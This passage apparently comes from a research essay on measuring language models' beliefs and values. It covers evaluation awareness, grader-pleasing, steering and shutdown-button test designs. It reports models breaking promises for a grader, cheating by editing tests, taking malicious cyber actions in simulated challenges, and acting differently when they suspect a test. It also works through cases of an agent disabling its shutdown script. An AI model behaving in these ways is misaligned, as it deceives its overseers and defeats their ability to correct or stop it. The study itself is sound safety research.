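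Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask whether a single hidden degree of belief can explain many different answers. They used 500 cases from each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, a model answered three questions about how likely something was and 13 that called for a decision. Smolin and Wilder inferred the model's belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, one stated probability provided more than 90% of this predictive power.

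Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. A bet that wins 2 points if an event happens and loses 1 otherwise is worth taking if the event's probability is above 1/3. The same threshold applies to raising an alarm if missing the event is twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models used different thresholds for the two versions, and often required a higher probability to bet. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models.

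This is good evidence that strong models can apply one belief consistently when the instructions tell them what to value. It's weaker evidence that the stated probability matches that belief, because Smolin and Wilder set the scale of the hidden belief by assuming that the two are equal on average. Mr. Smith would also look consistent here, since he accepts a bet exactly when the odds he reports justify it. A test of attitudes to shutdown also can't rely on instructed values, because the tester wants to learn the model's own values.

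Smolin and Wilder also found that beliefs vary between conversations. They had two models reason about a case several times and asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a given case depended on the reasoning that preceded them. A researcher who asks for a probability in one conversation and records a decision in another may therefore be combining two different beliefs. Asking for both in the same conversation would avoid this, but mentioning a probability can change the decision, as it did with the diagnoses.

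Other studies give mixed results. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models decide whether to accept contracts for tasks they might fail, and found that their decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates of their chances of success. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Arka Pal and colleagues, which found that models with well-calibrated estimates don't always act consistently with them. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) looked for contradictions among a model's answers to 14 questions about a stock on a given day. On 48 of 100 occasions, someone betting against the answers could have made a guaranteed profit of at least 0.1% of the amount staked, though the profit reached 1% on only six. Contradictions this small would rarely change a conclusion about a model's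 values. A consistent bias is a greater danger, and searching for contradictions may not reveal it.

### Training a model to believe something new

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed models' beliefs instead of asking about them. They wanted to know whether models learn to satisfy the *grader*, the automated process that scores their work during training, or to do what users and developers want. The two aims lead to the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what people want.

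To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other learned the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to complete a coding task. The models were early and late versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run that included no safety training.

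| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Comparing two copies of the same model cancels out its motives other than pleasing the grader or the leadership. Let g be how much the model values pleasing the grader, l how much it values pleasing the leadership, and b how strongly it leans toward breaking the promise for any other reason. The advantage of breaking the promise is b + g − l for the copy that thinks the grader rewards completion, and b − g + l for the other copy. The difference is 2(g − l), which does not depend on b. A model whose only motive is to finish tasks would therefore break its promise equally often in both conditions.

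Both parties have to appear in the documents because models infer one party's wishes from the other's. In early trials with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favored a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership would want to comply with the law and adopted the style. Giving the two parties opposite wishes prevents this inference.

The method still cannot separate the strength of the preference from the strength of the belief. Suppose each copy assigns probability q to its documents' account and 1 − q to the opposite account. The difference between the copies is then 2(2q − 1)(g − l). This equals 2 for a model that fully believes the documents (q = 1) and has g − l = 1, but also for a model with q = 0.75 and g − l = 2. The late version of o3 may therefore care more about the grader than the early version did, or it may believe the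 documents more strongly.

Højmark and colleagues found the second explanation inadequate. They repeated the experiment with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and with every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. On average across 14 coding tests, the differences in favor of the grader grew during training, while those between the other parties changed little. Better absorption should have widened all the differences in proportion. This control is weaker than it looks, though, because proportional widening would also have left a difference that began near zero close to zero.

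The researchers also checked the method on versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please a known party. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other tests, the version trained to please users still slightly favored the grader, perhaps because the original model already did. The method also worked on models from the AI safety organization Redwood Research that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

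All this assumes that the documents changed the intended belief and nothing else. Højmark and colleagues didn't compare the models broadly before and after the extra training. The models sometimes failed to recall the new belief during a task, even when they could state it when asked directly. If a new model showed no difference between the two conditions, researchers couldn't tell whether it was indifferent to the grader or the documents had failed. The method also doesn't show why a model wants to please its grader. It may care about approval for its own sake, or want to avoid modification so that it can pursue something else.

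### The belief that one is being tested

One reason to use documents was that a model may treat a grader's preference as a test when the prompt states it. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.5 did this and submitted the code that users would prefer.

"Test" and "deployment" are states in the decision-theoretic sense because the outcome of each act depends on which one the agent is in. Disabling a shutdown script keeps a deployed agent running, but in a test it may only lead developers to retrain the agent. Suppose that, compared with complying, disabling the script is worth 10 to an agent in deployment and −20 in a test, and the agent gives a test probability t. The expected value of disabling it is then 10 − 30t. At t = 0.9 this is −17 and the agent complies, but at t = 0.1 it is 7 and the agent disables the script. An agent that doesn't mind being shut down would comply in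 both cases, so compliance at t = 0.9 doesn't show which kind of agent is being tested.

The belief can also make an agent look worse than it is. Suppose a destructive shortcut gains an agent 5 units of utility, and the agent loses 50 units if the damage is real but none if it is simulated. If the agent is 95% sure that its environment is a simulation, the shortcut's expected utility is 5 − 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, so the agent takes it. If the agent is only 50% sure, the expected utility is 5 − 0.5 × 50 = −20, so it doesn't.

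Evaluators faced this problem with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute gave the model simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to plant harmful code in an open-source project. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it took such actions in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how far this affected its actions. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly judges to be fake, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones. But models from other developers have wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before exceeding their instructions,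 so a model's judgment that a target is fake is a poor safeguard.

Developers usually measure the belief by counting how often a model mentions it while reasoning. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks and found signs of the belief in 9.6% of Astra's attempts, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found it in 41.1% of Astra's attempts at one high level of reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum. Partly because of these rates and partly because it had little time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence in either direction.

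OpenAI also checked whether the belief could explain Astra's better record in the replayed tasks. Astra had 53% fewer serious lapses than Sol overall, and about 57% fewer in the tasks where neither model mentioned a test. So suspicion that the models voiced doesn't explain the improvement. But a model may suspect a test without mentioning it, and Anthropic, another AI company, reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes does.

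*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates a model's suspicion that it is being tested into suspicion caused by the task and suspicion caused by the test environment. A dangerous request may look like a test wherever it appears. If deployed models receive the same requests, they will be just as suspicious, and the test still represents deployment fairly. Suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment would disappear in deployment, and the good behavior might disappear too. A shutdown request in the middle of a task could cause either kind of suspicion.

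Researchers have also tried to change the belief. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model whose rate of producing a particular marker depends strongly on whether the prompt looks like an evaluation. Telling the model that it was in an evaluation made the marker more frequent, and telling it that it wasn't almost eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also evaluate deployed models. A tester who says "this is deployment" may therefore not have ruled out evaluation, the state that matters to the model.

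Researchers can also change the model's belief by *steering*. They find a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes test-like prompts from ordinary ones, then add or remove it while the model runs. In the marker experiment, steering worked less well than changing the prompt. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that suppressing patterns linked to tests and monitoring made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse but had only a limited effect on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

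The self-preservation result is the most relevant to the shutdown question. If the suppression worked, Mythos Preview's behavior there didn't depend much on suspecting a test. But the model may have kept the belief in some other form, or it may have had no motive to resist whether or not it suspected a test. The increase in cooperation with misuse is also ambiguous. The model may have been more cautious before because it thought it was being watched, or the steering may have weakened its caution in general.

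### Reading beliefs and values inside the model

The simplest tool for reading a model's internal activity is a *probe*, which turns that activity into a score. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) describes a probe for the belief that one is being tested. As the model reads a prompt, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers for each word or part of a word. The probe multiplies these numbers by fixed weights, adds them up and averages the results over the prompt. The researchers checked how well the scores separated two kinds of prompt in a dataset other than the one they had used to build the probe.

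A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that the model uses it. The score might reflect a feature that tests often share, such as a multiple-choice format, and that feature might not affect the model's choices. Yamin and colleagues add that many probes learn from examples labeled by researchers. The labels bring in outside information, which makes it harder to treat the score as the model's own belief.

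Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results from a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In one simulated conversation with a user who had become heavily dependent on it, the model declined to make major decisions for the user and encouraged contact with friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the translations described the conversation as, among other things, a "reward-model scoring example". In other cases, the translations suggested that the model thought it was being tested on whether it would refuse a request, and it complied anyway. The same apparent belief accompanied good behavior in one case and bad behavior in others, so the belief alone would not have predicted the model's behavior. The cases came from an early version of the model, mostly from transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring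 had flagged, so they don't show how common such beliefs are.

Separating a probability from a value inside a network would take a more careful design. Suppose researchers find activity that increases when a prompt makes a button press more likely. It might represent the chance of a press, or it might represent the expected loss, which is that chance multiplied by how much the model would lose. Four prompts could tell these apart:

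| Chance of a press | Loss if there is a press | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 8 |

If the researchers used only the prompts with a loss of 1, both quantities would quadruple together. With all four prompts, activity that represents the chance should stay the same when only the loss changes. The researchers would have to assume that what the prompt describes as a loss is also a loss for the model.

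Steering can then test whether the activity affects choices. The factory agent gives a press a probability of 0.1 and values a safe stop at 1, so it will give up 0.1 units of output for a safe stop. If steering raises the probability to 0.5, the agent will give up 0.5 units and should also forecast a press half the time. If steering instead raises the value of a safe stop to 5, the agent will still give up 0.5 units, but its forecast should stay at 0.1. Researchers who recorded only how much output the agent gave up would see the same effect in both cases. Højmark and colleagues describe a real intervention of this general kind, in which Anthropic steered Claude Fable 5 against its representation of graders. This changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training, which is better evidence than a probe alone that the representation had been guiding its choices.

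Even a successful intervention doesn't establish what the representation normally does. Strong steering may put the network into a condition that never occurs in ordinary use, or disturb several representations at once. A weak effect is also hard to interpret, because the network may store the same information elsewhere, or use one representation to answer questions about the button and another to decide what to do.

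An accurate forecast inside the network would still be useful evidence. If a model's internal activity represented a 0.2 probability that the button would be pressed, but its choices ignored that possibility, disbelief would be a less likely explanation. The model might instead be indifferent to what happens after a press, or its planning might override the forecast, as with the subagents that assume the button is unpressed. Indifference may be hard to find inside the network, because a model could value the two button states equally without representing that their values are equal.

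### The same designs with a shutdown button

A tester could ask the two factory agents, who would each give up 0.1 units for a safe stop, how probable a press is. If one says 0.1 and the other says 0.5, the tester can infer that a safe stop is worth 1 unit to the first and 0.2 to the second. To check these answers as Yamin and colleagues did, the tester would need many runs in which operators sometimes pressed the button. If the amount the agents gave up for safe stops predicted presses better than their stated probabilities did, the agents would know more than they reported. An agent that believed the probability was 0.5 but consistently reported 0.1 could still pass this check, and it would appear to value safe stops five times as much as it does.

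Instilling beliefs in a model would test indifference more directly. One copy of the model would learn from documents that its button is disconnected, and another would learn that the button works and that operators press it half the time. Both sets of documents should describe the operators' wishes in the same way, so that a copy doesn't become more compliant just because it has inferred that the operators want to be able to stop it. Suppose an agent gives up 1 unit by jamming the button, and any agent that isn't indifferent values continuing 10 units more than shutdown.

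| Agent | Copy taught that the button is disconnected | Copy taught that the button works |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to shutdown | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |
| Prefers to continue | Leaves it alone | Jams it, since 0.5 × 10 is more than 1 |
| Prefers to continue, but still thinks a press has probability 0.05 | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone, since 0.05 × 10 is less than 1 |
| Prefers to continue, but thinks jamming never works | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |

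A change in behavior would reveal a preference that the false belief had hidden. If behavior didn't change, the result would be harder to interpret, because the agents in the last two rows behave just like the indifferent one. The tester would need another pair of copies, one that believed jamming works and one that didn't, and some evidence that all the copies used their new beliefs during the task. Steering could also make the agent less suspicious of a test while it decided whether to jam the button.

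Højmark and colleagues suggest using their method on other dispositions, but their experiments concerned graders, users and developers. Neither Yamin and colleagues nor Smolin and Wilder studied beliefs about a shutdown button. Cullen and colleagues came closer, but their results don't show whether the models believed the chances of shutdown stated in the prompts. Researchers could start with the models Cullen and colleagues trained, instill different beliefs about whether the process for delaying shutdown works, and check whether Qwen still starts that process about three times in ten.
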